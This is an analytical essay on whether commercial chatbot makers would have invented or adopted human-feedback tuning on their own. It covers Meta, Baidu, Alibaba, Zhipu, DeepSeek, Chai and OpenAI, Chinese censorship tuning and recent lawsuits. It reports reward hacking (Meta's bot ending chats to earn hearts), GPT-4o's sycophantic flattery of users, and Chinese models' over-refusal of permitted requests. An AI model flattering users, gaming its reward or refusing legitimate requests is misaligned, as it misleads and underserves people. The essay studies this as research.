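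This differs from RLHF only in the algorithm, and Xu and colleagues say that methods of this type can be seen as simple forms of reinforcement learning.

Meta's researchers compared ways of using the feedback on a smaller version of BlenderBot with 3 billion parameters. Training it directly on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made little difference. Using the reward model to label all of the bot's messages helped much more, because this gave the bot many more examples to learn from.

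For the full-size model, crowdworkers' ratings improved with each of three rounds:

| Model | Replies rated good (%) |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3 |
| After one round | 88.7 |
| After two rounds | 90.9 |
| After three rounds (BlenderBot 3x) | 94.4 |

This test used only contexts the team considered safe, so the figures don't show how the bot would handle a troll. Members of the public also preferred the new version, giving a thumbs-up to 3.5% of its messages compared with 2.1% for BlenderBot 3. They flagged slightly more of its messages as nonsensical or repetitive, while crowdworkers flagged fewer. The public's numbers are so small that the difference may mean little, but nonsense was the most common fault in both sets of ratings.

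During training, the team also noticed that their reward model was not giving lower scores to replies with repeated phrases and missing punctuation, a familiar weakness of reward models. They added rules to catch these replies.

Training against the reward model improved the bot's replies on average but did not make them safer. In the most hostile conversations, the small model's replies were safe 64.2% of the time before this training and 59.8% afterwards, even though the reward model had learned partly from safety data. Baked-in safety raised this to over 99%, but at first the bot also gave its prepared safe reply in harmless conversations, and its score from the reward model fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. Varying the wording of the safe reply to suit the conversation helped, and the score recovered fully once the team also trained the bot not to give such replies in harmless conversations.

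### How independent was Meta?

On the first test, the BlenderBot team was well outside the AI safety community. Everyone in the group worked for Facebook or Meta, apart from a few collaborators and interns at universities. When they wrote about safety, they mostly meant offensive language, bias and bad advice, and their stated aims did not include keeping advanced AI under human control.

Li and colleagues published seven months before Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, so they can't have copied it. Hancock and colleagues could have read that paper, but they do not cite it, and their method grew out of the group's earlier research on learning from comments. The early work is good evidence that a company's researchers could think of asking users for feedback, predicting their satisfaction and training a chatbot on the results without the safety community. However, they did not develop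 a reward model that could score new replies and guide the generator's training.

Meta's BlenderBot team knew about RLHF by 2022, when Shuster and colleagues cited the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's paper on RLHF as evidence that fine-tuning works. In 2023, Xu and colleagues trained their reward model partly on conversations that Anthropic had collected. Because BlenderBot 3x came out that year, from people who had read the safety-linked papers and used their data, it is weaker evidence for the market-demand claim than it would have been in 2019. It is better evidence that RLHF had rivals, since people who knew about RLHF could still prefer another algorithm.

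Even the independent early work is weak evidence about what commercial pressure would have produced, because BlenderBot was a research project. Meta was giving away the smaller models, the code and the conversations of users who had agreed to share them. The team wanted other researchers to be able to study how chatbots learn from the public, and complained that companies with commercial chatbots kept such data to themselves. Meta may have hoped to profit eventually, but BlenderBot didn't have to make money.

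When Meta did adopt RLHF, it used the published method. For the chat version of Llama 2, released in July 2023, it collected choices between pairs of replies and trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The Llama 2 paper credits Ouyang and colleagues for the form of the training loss. Meta used the reward models for reinforcement learning and also to select the chat model's best replies, which the model then learned to imitate. This second use was much the same as the reward-based learning that had worked so poorly on BlenderBot 2.

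## Did Chinese chatbot makers find human-feedback tuning themselves or copy it?

They mostly copied it. Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek adopted RLHF after ChatGPT came out, and all three cited OpenAI's papers on it. The best candidate for an independent discovery is a project at Baidu, China's leading search engine company, which published its method in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release.

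### Baidu's Diamante

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback*, tried to improve PLATO-XL, a Baidu chatbot with 11 billion parameters. PLATO-XL had learned from social media comments, and its replies made sense but were often dull. The team thought this was probably because comment threads are public group discussions, which differ from a private chat between two people, and because the reply to which a model assigns the highest probability is not always one that people like.

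To collect better conversations, the team asked annotators to write an opening line, such as a question about a cat that sheds in spring. PLATO-XL generated seven possible replies, and the annotator selected one, revised one, or wrote a new one. Each conversation continued this way for at least seven rounds. The resulting dataset, called Diamante, has 6,838 conversations and 98,115 messages. Annotators used PLATO-XL's replies unchanged 18% of the time. The rest were split about equally between revised replies and new ones.

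This procedure also produced comparisons at no extra cost, because an annotator who settled on one reply had passed over the others on the screen. The team assumed that the annotator's reply h was better than a suggestion m from PLATO-XL, and that both were better than a reply r picked at random from elsewhere in the dataset. It trained the model to minimise

loss = −log p(h) − ⅓ [ log σ(s(h) − s(m)) + log σ(s(h) − s(r)) + log σ(s(m) − s(r)) ]

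Here p(h) is the probability the model gives to the annotator's reply, and s is a score the same model outputs. The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Each term in the brackets has the same form as the loss for an RLHF reward model.

Diamante uses these scores for sample-and-rank when replying to users, so it combines that method with supervised fine-tuning. LaMDA also used one model to write and score replies, but Google's team taught it the two skills in sequence, while Baidu's team taught them together so that learning one would not make the model forget the other. Because both skills share the same parameters, the preference terms may have improved the model's writing a little, but they don't directly make a good reply more probable.

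To test the method, the team had each model talk to itself for five rounds from 50 opening lines. Crowdworkers rated the results from 0 to 2. For engagingness, they judged whether they would want a long conversation with the speaker.

| Version | Coherence | Informativeness | Safety | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO-XL | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| Trained only to imitate annotators' replies | 1.91 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 1.60 |
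| Full Diamante method | 1.95 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 1.86 |

Imitation accounts for a little over half of the gain in engagingness. The rest came from the preference scores, probably because they improved the choice among candidates. When the team mixed an annotator's reply with PLATO-XL's seven suggestions, the full model ranked the annotator's reply first 54% of the time. The version without preference training, which ranked replies by their probability, ranked it first 11% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing. The test may overstate how well the full model recognises good replies, because people had written or edited most of the winning replies and the model could have learned to recognise human writing instead.

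Baidu's own data specialists also talked to the finished bot, Diamante, and to four commercial ones, and crowdworkers rated the conversations. Diamante scored 1.90 for engagingness, Alibaba's Tmall Genie 1.25, XiaoIce 1.15 and Apple's Siri 0.75. The true gap may be smaller, because Siri wasn't designed for long conversations and the people who chatted with the bots worked for Baidu.

Lu and colleagues at Baidu knew about RLHF. They cite InstructGPT, WebGPT and two papers from Anthropic, and warn that developers who use reinforcement learning must not optimise too much or let the model lose other abilities. They credit one of the Anthropic papers, by Askell and colleagues, with finding that ranking replies works better than the yes-or-no labels Google used for LaMDA. Research from the safety community therefore supported at least one important part of Diamante's design.

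The other influences were chatbot papers from Google, Amazon, MIT and Facebook. Baidu's team said it wanted to make conversation more engaging and to make up for a shortage of good Chinese data. It could probably have built much the same ranker without Anthropic's paper, since Microsoft's researchers had trained one on pairs of Reddit comments two years earlier. Like Google's LaMDA team, Baidu's team had a large generator and a working scorer but did not use the scorer for reinforcement learning.

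### Alibaba looks for something simpler

Alibaba's research arm published an alternative to RLHF in April 2023, less than five months after the launch of ChatGPT. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) builds on InstructGPT's three stages and proposes a replacement for the last one. OpenAI had used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for that stage. PPO has many settings to adjust and normally keeps four models in memory: the model in training, a copy of the original, the reward model and a "value model" that predicts how much reward to expect. RRHF needs only one or two models and about 30 more lines of code than supervised fine-tuning.

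In RRHF, the developers first collect several replies to each prompt, from the model itself, from other models or from people, and rank them with a reward model or human labels. During training, the model calculates how probable it finds each reply, as an average log probability per token. The loss adds a penalty whenever a worse reply is more probable than a better one:

ranking loss = sum over pairs of max(0, p(worse) − p(better))

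If the averages are −1.2 for the worse reply and −1.5 for the better one, the penalty is 0.3. It falls to zero once the better reply's average is at least as high as the worse one's. The model also learns to imitate the highest-ranked reply.

Human judges preferred RRHF's replies to PPO's 27% of the time and PPO's 25% of the time, and called the rest ties. The trained model's average reward was close to what the original model got by generating four replies and keeping the best. RRHF had in effect trained the benefit of sample-and-rank into the model, so users no longer had to wait for several drafts. The team also had to cut off any reply in which the model started to write the user's next message, because the model could otherwise have raised its score by making up praise from the user.

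RRHF took the idea of ranking replies by their probability from research on summarisation, so it was not just a copy of InstructGPT. Yuan and colleagues still borrowed heavily. They tested RRHF on an Anthropic dataset of human preferences and trained a demonstration model, Wombat, on replies from ChatGPT and InstructGPT, among others.

Alibaba used the original method for its main chatbot. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes reinforcement learning with PPO "following the approaches of" Ouyang and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues. It also credits Anthropic's researchers with the idea of training the reward model on a very large set of comparisons before fine-tuning it on better ones. Alibaba's additions were mostly practical, such as a system of about 6,600 tags for choosing a varied set of prompts.

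Fine-tuning the reward model raised its accuracy from 63% to 75% on one set of Alibaba's own comparisons, but lowered it from 77% to 74% on one of Anthropic's sets. A company that borrows the method may therefore need its own raters. On 300 instructions in Chinese, annotators clearly preferred the RLHF version of Qwen to the one with only supervised fine-tuning, though the RLHF version was still behind GPT-4. The motive was to make a usable product. According to the *Qwen Technical Report*, models with only pre-training are usually unsuitable as assistants.

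### What Zhipu had to fix

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of making RLHF work in a commercial chatbot. The researchers, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, worked on ChatGLM, a free assistant. They call InstructGPT's procedure the standard one and followed it closely, but ran into several problems.

The team's annotators made 221,866 comparisons and tended to prefer longer replies. A reward model trained on these choices might simply reward length. The team therefore grouped the pairs by how much the two replies differed in length and balanced each group so that the longer reply won as often as it lost.

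The reward model also gave very different scores to different kinds of task. If it typically gave stories 5 and mathematical answers 1, a mediocre story would score higher than an excellent proof. The team therefore generated a reference reply to each prompt in advance and rewarded the chatbot only for beating that reply's score.

After RLHF, ChatGLM got worse in some ways that barely affected its reward model scores. When asked who it was, it answered "an AI assistant" instead of ChatGLM. It also made errors in JSON, a data format that other software has to be able to read. To prevent this, the team had the model keep imitating some human-written examples during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's published method was evidently not enough for a company with customers, although most of the fixes were small.

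In a test on 400 Chinese instructions, the RLHF version won 30% of comparisons against the supervised version, lost 15% and tied the rest. It did best in creative writing, where it won 40% and lost 8%, while in mathematics it won 16% and lost 14%. The reward model matched people's choices only about 65% of the time, roughly as often as the one Meta built for Llama 2. Replies became about a quarter longer despite the work on length bias, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the added length may explain some of the improvement in their automatic tests.

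### DeepSeek and the shift away from human raters

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, a model that learned to reason mainly from problems whose answers a program could check. Most conversations have no such answers, so DeepSeek also trained reward models for helpfulness and safety, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. Their account of RLHF cites Christiano and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues.

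For helpfulness, the team used 66,000 pairs of replies judged by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The model judged each pair four times, with the replies in random order because AI judges can favour whichever comes first. The team kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure that winners and losers were of similar length overall. For safety, it trained a second model on replies to 106,000 prompts, labelled safe or unsafe according to the team's guidelines. The helpfulness stage was not strictly human-feedback tuning, though people's judgements may have influenced how DeepSeek-V3 judged replies.

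The biggest technical novelty was DeepSeek's own algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company designed to be simpler and cheaper than PPO. It does without the value model. For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies, 16 in R1's case, and training compares each reply's reward r with the others:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If four replies score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3. Training makes the last reply more likely and the first two less likely, and does not push the third either way.

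Training for too long against the helpfulness model made R1 worse. In one run, the reward kept rising while R1's performance on programming contest problems fell. The team therefore used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. This stage still raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, from 75.6 to 92.3. But an AI model judges ArenaHard, and Guo and colleagues had used the test's judging format to label their training pairs, so some of the improvement was to be expected. Public votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two replies without knowing which models wrote them, are better evidence. A week after its release, R1 shared first place there in a ranking adjusted for differences in style.

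Chinese developers started from the 2022 recipe, but their newer models use much more complicated ones. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on several kinds of media, with a "unified verifier system" supplying the rewards. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first trains specialist models with fine-tuning and GRPO. It then combines them through on-policy distillation, in which a single model writes replies and learns to match the specialists' predictions for them. Distillation replaced a reinforcement learning stage that had mixed different tasks.

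### Why copying says little about invention

The Qwen report does not show whether Alibaba would have invented RLHF by 2024 if OpenAI had never existed. Once OpenAI published the method, Alibaba's engineers would have read about it and used it either way, so the report would look the same.

Copying the method still shows demand for it. Zhipu collected more than 220,000 comparisons and did a lot of engineering for a method that won 30% of comparisons and lost 15%, which suggests that even a moderate improvement was worth the effort. Zhipu and Alibaba could want that improvement without worrying about losing control of advanced AI.

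RRHF and GRPO are slightly better evidence of invention, because they show that Chinese teams could devise new ways to train models with rewards. But both teams already knew that human-feedback tuning worked, and were looking for a version that needed less computing power. OpenAI's researchers did not have that assurance in 2019. A company is much more likely to spend months on a difficult training method if a competitor has already built a popular product with it.

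After ChatGPT's release, companies could also absorb the results of RLHF unintentionally. Guo and colleagues write that the web pages used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They say they did not add this text on purpose. A model trained on it may still pick up some of the behaviour that OpenAI's raters rewarded, so fully independent development is hard to find after 2022, even in teams that haven't read OpenAI's papers.

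### Tuning for the state

Chinese companies also have to satisfy their government. Tencent withdrew XiaoIce from QQ in 2017, most likely because of political pressure. China's first rules specifically for generative AI came in 2023. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, reports that seven government departments issued them on 10 July, to take effect on 15 August.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* apply to services offered to the public there. According to a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, output must fit "socialist core values" and must not spread illegal, harmful or false information. Providers are responsible for the sources of their training data, and must protect personal privacy and prevent discrimination in the data and the algorithms. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang say the rules focus particularly on the safety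 and security of information content.

Some provisions are directly relevant to human-feedback tuning. Developers who use human labellers must give them clear instructions, train them and check samples of their work. If a provider finds that its service has produced illegal content, it must remove the content and correct the fault. The rules list further training of the model as one way to correct it.

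Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment. The technical requirements for these assessments include questions that a model should refuse and others that it should answer, some of them about China's political system and history. To pass, a model must therefore give acceptable answers to some political questions and decline others, so a company can't block every message that mentions politics. Tuning the model is an easier way to get this mix of answers and refusals than using a list of forbidden words.

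Baidu published Diamante almost a year before the 2023 rules, and Alibaba published RRHF three months before them, so the rules cannot explain why Chinese companies took an interest in human-feedback tuning. But the rules can affect what the companies tune for. Zhipu's annotators, for example, checked replies for harmful or toxic content and for anything that could "potentially provoke controversy". Customers and the government might both want replies checked for controversy. The state's demands are also partly commercial demands in China, because a company has no customers there if it cannot legally offer its chatbot.

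### Are political refusals in the model or in a filter?

A chatbot can refuse a question because its developers tuned it to, or because separate software blocks the reply. DeepSeek describes the second arrangement in its official service, where a program compares each user message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a set of safety standards, and the system withdraws the reply if DeepSeek-V3 flags the conversation as unsafe. Most of the standards, such as those against hate speech and advice on crime, would be familiar anywhere. Another requires replies to follow "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", and one prohibits advice on getting around network restrictions.

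This filter is part of DeepSeek's service, not R1 itself, which anyone can download. Guo and colleagues rate R1's safety as moderate without the filter and much better with it. They advise other companies that offer R1 to build a similar filter with their own standards. The ratings are for safety in general, so we can't tell from them how many of the political refusals come from the filter.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tries to distinguish refusals that come from training from those that come from software outside the model by looking at how models refuse questions about political figures. An error or a repeated, prewritten message points to outside software, while a refusal the model writes itself points to training. All the models in the study wrote some refusals themselves, and Qwen, Russia's YandexGPT and France's Mistral did so most often. This does not prove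 that Alibaba tuned Qwen to avoid politics, because the study sometimes counted a reply as a refusal when the model only said that it did not know who the person was.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) provides more evidence that training is involved. The Chinese models it tested were much more likely to refuse requests that involved organising people than requests that only expressed a political opinion, even when the planned activity was legal, peaceful and in support of the government. This matches the concern with mobilisation in China's rules. But the models also refused 42% of anti-government requests that had little potential to mobilise anyone.

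The researchers then gave the models the same material in Chinese and asked them to classify it instead of responding to it. Three models completed the task without refusing and correctly classified 95.2% of the harmless criticism as non-mobilising. A filter that reacts to sensitive words in the user's message would probably have blocked this task too, so such a filter is unlikely to fully explain these three models' earlier refusals. A filter on the replies could still explain some of them. If the cause is mostly tuning, the models may have learned to refuse more than they need to because their developers face a bigger penalty for a forbidden answer than for an unhelpful one.

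## What do chatbots become when tuned for what users reward?

Chatbots tuned for what users reward usually become more enjoyable to talk to, but less reliable in ways that users do not notice or do not mind. The InstructGPT team used RLHF to try to make a model helpful, truthful and harmless, whereas a company with a consumer chatbot mainly wants people to come back. These aims overlap, because few people return to a bot that talks nonsense. Chai Research, Meta and OpenAI have published results from tuning on their users' behaviour, which help show how far the aims overlap.

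### Chai tunes for longer conversations

Chai runs an app where people talk to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argue that the critical property of such a bot is how engaging and entertaining it is. They cite Christiano and colleagues and say that InstructGPT inspired their method, so Chai adopted the reward model from earlier work but chose its own target.

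Paying people to rank replies seemed slow and expensive, so the team took its labels from users' behavior. One label recorded whether the conversation continued. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. In a chat with ten replies, the first eight get a 1 and the last two a 0. Another label recorded whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply. The app also asked for star ratings on 5% of replies.

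The continuation label is crude. Someone who leaves to catch a bus marks down two good replies, and so does someone who leaves because they got what they came for. Over millions of chats, departures unrelated to the replies average out, but satisfied departures don't, because a reply that settles the matter tends to end the conversation.

Chai's chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. The app used sample-and-rank with four candidate replies, which the team called a first step towards reinforcement learning. With 12 million training examples, a reward model trained on the continuation label made conversations 51% longer than without a reward model, and one trained on the retry label made them 21% longer. Drawing 16 candidates instead of four added about another 14%, but the team stayed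 with four. Extra candidates took more computing power and time, and an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

Star ratings were less useful. Of the messages users rated, 84% got the full four stars, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings made no clear difference to conversation length. A reward model that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, so the team apparently learned more from what people disliked.

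The most interesting test lasted 30 days and followed new users to see who came back. The table compares the bot using each of three reward models with the same bot using none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

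The reward model that increased conversation length the most increased retention the least. This suggests that XiaoIce's makers were right not to judge a bot by the length of its current chats. However, each retention result has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows may be chance, and the paper still has the placeholder "X%" in place of some results.

### Meta trains on hearts

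Users of the Meta AI assistant can attach a heart to a message, and about one message in 1,000 gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, arguing that paid annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities.

They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This does not show that earning hearts makes users stay, since cheerful users might both give more hearts and come back more. But the reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

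The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, built from annotators' judgements, and differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
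| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both tuned versions. In absolute terms, the 28% gain meant about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Hearts are supposed to indicate a wider satisfaction that most users never express, so this is not the whole benefit, but 16% of the helpfulness score is a lot to give up.

The "bye" column shows a case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. The version with the most weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. They also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

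Hearts carried almost no information about some things alignment researchers care about. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave lower scores to refusals, even appropriate ones, because users rarely gave them hearts. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to correct for the bias against refusals.

Chai and Meta both wanted users to come back. Chai measured whether users kept talking, and its conversations got longer. Meta measured how often users gave heart reactions, and its chatbot said goodbye more often.

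### Meta's companions

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, a product closer to Chai's. One of its authors, Jason Weston, had worked on BlenderBot from the beginning. By this time Meta was using the full set of modern tuning methods, including DPO and reinforcement learning, and paid annotators chose the more engaging of two replies.

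The stated goal was engagement, which the team measured by breadth (roughly, how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they used them when they did). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the previous version in one-week A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the failure. A reward model trained on conversations with the public scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual range, while one trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. Real users showed no gain in breadth, and depth fell by 2.9%. The bot also used far too many emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard against the reward model, and decided later versions should not win more than 65% of such comparisons.

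Meta's companion team also considered training directly on signals from users, as Han and colleagues had, but decided against it. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to clarifying questions, so a model trained on these ratings would learn not to ask. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. The team therefore used these signals only to help select replies for the model to imitate.

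The characters got better at some things and worse at others as they were tuned for engagement. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, although annotators had also been marking and rewriting such replies, so the drop cannot be credited to engagement tuning alone. Needless refusals to the public fell from over 20% to under 5%. But version 7 scored lower than the Llama model it came from on a hard mathematics test (50.5% against 68.0%) and a programming test (66.6% against 86.0%). These losses may not matter to people looking for a companion, but they would be a problem for a company selling the same model as a tutor, and its engagement figures would not show them.

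### OpenAI withdraws an update

A sycophantic chatbot tells people what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

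OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked like an improvement, had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

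None of OpenAI's checks before launch measured sycophancy. The evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and now says this was the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to this version than to the others. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI's most vocal users hated it after its full release. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

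OpenAI is a poor example of a team outside the safety community, because it had safety staff and had already named sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. The episode therefore shows how giving thumbs-up data too much weight can affect a model, but not what a company without safety staff would have done. Such a company would presumably have had fewer people in a position to object. But OpenAI put its metrics ahead of the objections, so employing people who understand a problem is evidently not enough to keep it out of the product.

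### Replika and Character.AI

Replika and Character.AI, two of the best-known companion apps, would be a natural test of what companies tune for when safety research is not part of their purpose. But Nie and colleagues describe the design and methods of both as opaque, and former insiders have mostly described how people reacted to the product.

In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. OpenAI's staff argued about whether to keep supplying the app. The two companies eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen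 Krueger, who did policy research at OpenAI, later said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

Replika's customers were hardly asking for restraint. The pressure came from people at its supplier whose job was safety and policy.

### Press, lawsuits and regulators

Other pressures have since pushed companies towards harmlessness, and bad publicity is the quickest. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days because users ridiculed it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. By late 2025 ChatGPT was encouraging users to take breaks in long sessions, and OpenAI had begun searching conversations for signs of self-harm.

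Advertisers could push in the same direction, since few brands would want to appear beside a conversation about suicide. But advertisers also pay for attention. In a complaint quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, Idaho's attorney general alleges that as users came to trust and depend on ChatGPT more, they engaged with it more, which raised OpenAI's revenue from subscribers and advertising partners.

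Legal pressure on chatbot companies has grown. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies, and to Replika and Character.AI, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs (ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). Kentucky then sued Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot, and reports that some companies had already started to change their practices in case they were investigated next. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI under product liability law, treating ChatGPT as a defective product (The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). That month Fortune (2026) reported that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI over users' safety while it was preparing to go public, when a company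 has particular reason to avoid scandal.

On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and of failing to protect children and other vulnerable users. The states object to how the chatbot behaves as well as how OpenAI advertised it. According to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, Arizona accuses the company of concealing features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and says the design maximises the time people spend on it.

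Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri conceded that no system is perfect and pointed to protections such as parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate models. The company says it will keep improving them and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and that some of the allegations may concern earlier events. The states have not yet proved their claims in court.

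The states want penalties, damages and the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. If they win, a design that keeps people talking could become expensive. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want OpenAI not to develop models able to improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. This demand has little to do with flattery. It reflects the safety community's central worry, which reached the complaint through politics rather than through customers.

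China has regulated emotional dependence directly. A draft published in the last days of 2025 targeted addiction and other psychological harm from companions and chatbots, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Five government bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The risks the authorities had identified included emotional dependency and psychological harm, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The final rules seem narrower than the draft. Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* (2026) reports that they cover only services that offer sustained emotional interaction, not customer service bots or productivity tools.

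China's 2023 rules for generative AI were mostly about what a chatbot may say. Article 19 of the new rules also requires providers to give users a convenient way to exit (Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). A reward model like Chai's, which counts the end of every conversation as a failure, could train a bot to delay those exits. The new rules are less than five months old, so it is too early to say whether they have changed how Chinese companies tune their companion chatbots.

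Lawsuits and regulations are separate from customer demand, but they change what it costs to sell a flattering chatbot. They work slowly and mainly address harm with documented evidence, such as a death or a child's chat log. Courts would have much less evidence of harm from a chatbot that makes millions of people slightly too sure of themselves.

### Does flattery lose customers in the long run?

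A defender of the market could reply that these companies were measuring the wrong thing. People stop trusting a friend who praises everything, and a business that buys a coding assistant soon finds out if it praises broken code. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came to do, and that it tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. On this view, a company that tuned for retention over months would end up with an honest, restrained chatbot without help from safety researchers.

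Chai's results give this some support. Avoiding replies that users rejected brought back more people than prolonging conversations did. Meta's version 12 does too, because people used the over-trained, emoji-laden bot less, and the company corrected the problem for purely commercial reasons.

The argument is strongest where customers can check the work. Nie and colleagues point out that developers of assistants have objective tests and rewards that a program can verify, while developers of companions have only people's subjective reactions. Users may come back tomorrow whether they asked for working code or asked if their business idea is brilliant, but only those who asked for code will have learned whether the answer was right.

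Tracking return visits did not reveal the flattery in GPT-4o. The sycophantic update had better daily return numbers than the other candidates, which was part of why OpenAI chose it. Users might have tired of it after a few months, but OpenAI withdrew it before anyone could find out. The most vocal users forced the withdrawal, and they may not have been typical.

Satisfied and dependent users also look the same in retention figures. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. A company that counted only visits would have recorded them as some of its best customers. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot more.

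The market's defenders have even more trouble explaining what happened after OpenAI made ChatGPT safer. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Outside experts found it better at recognising mental health problems, but some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that competition was fiercer than ever. The accompanying memo's goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began to let customers choose a friendlier personality.

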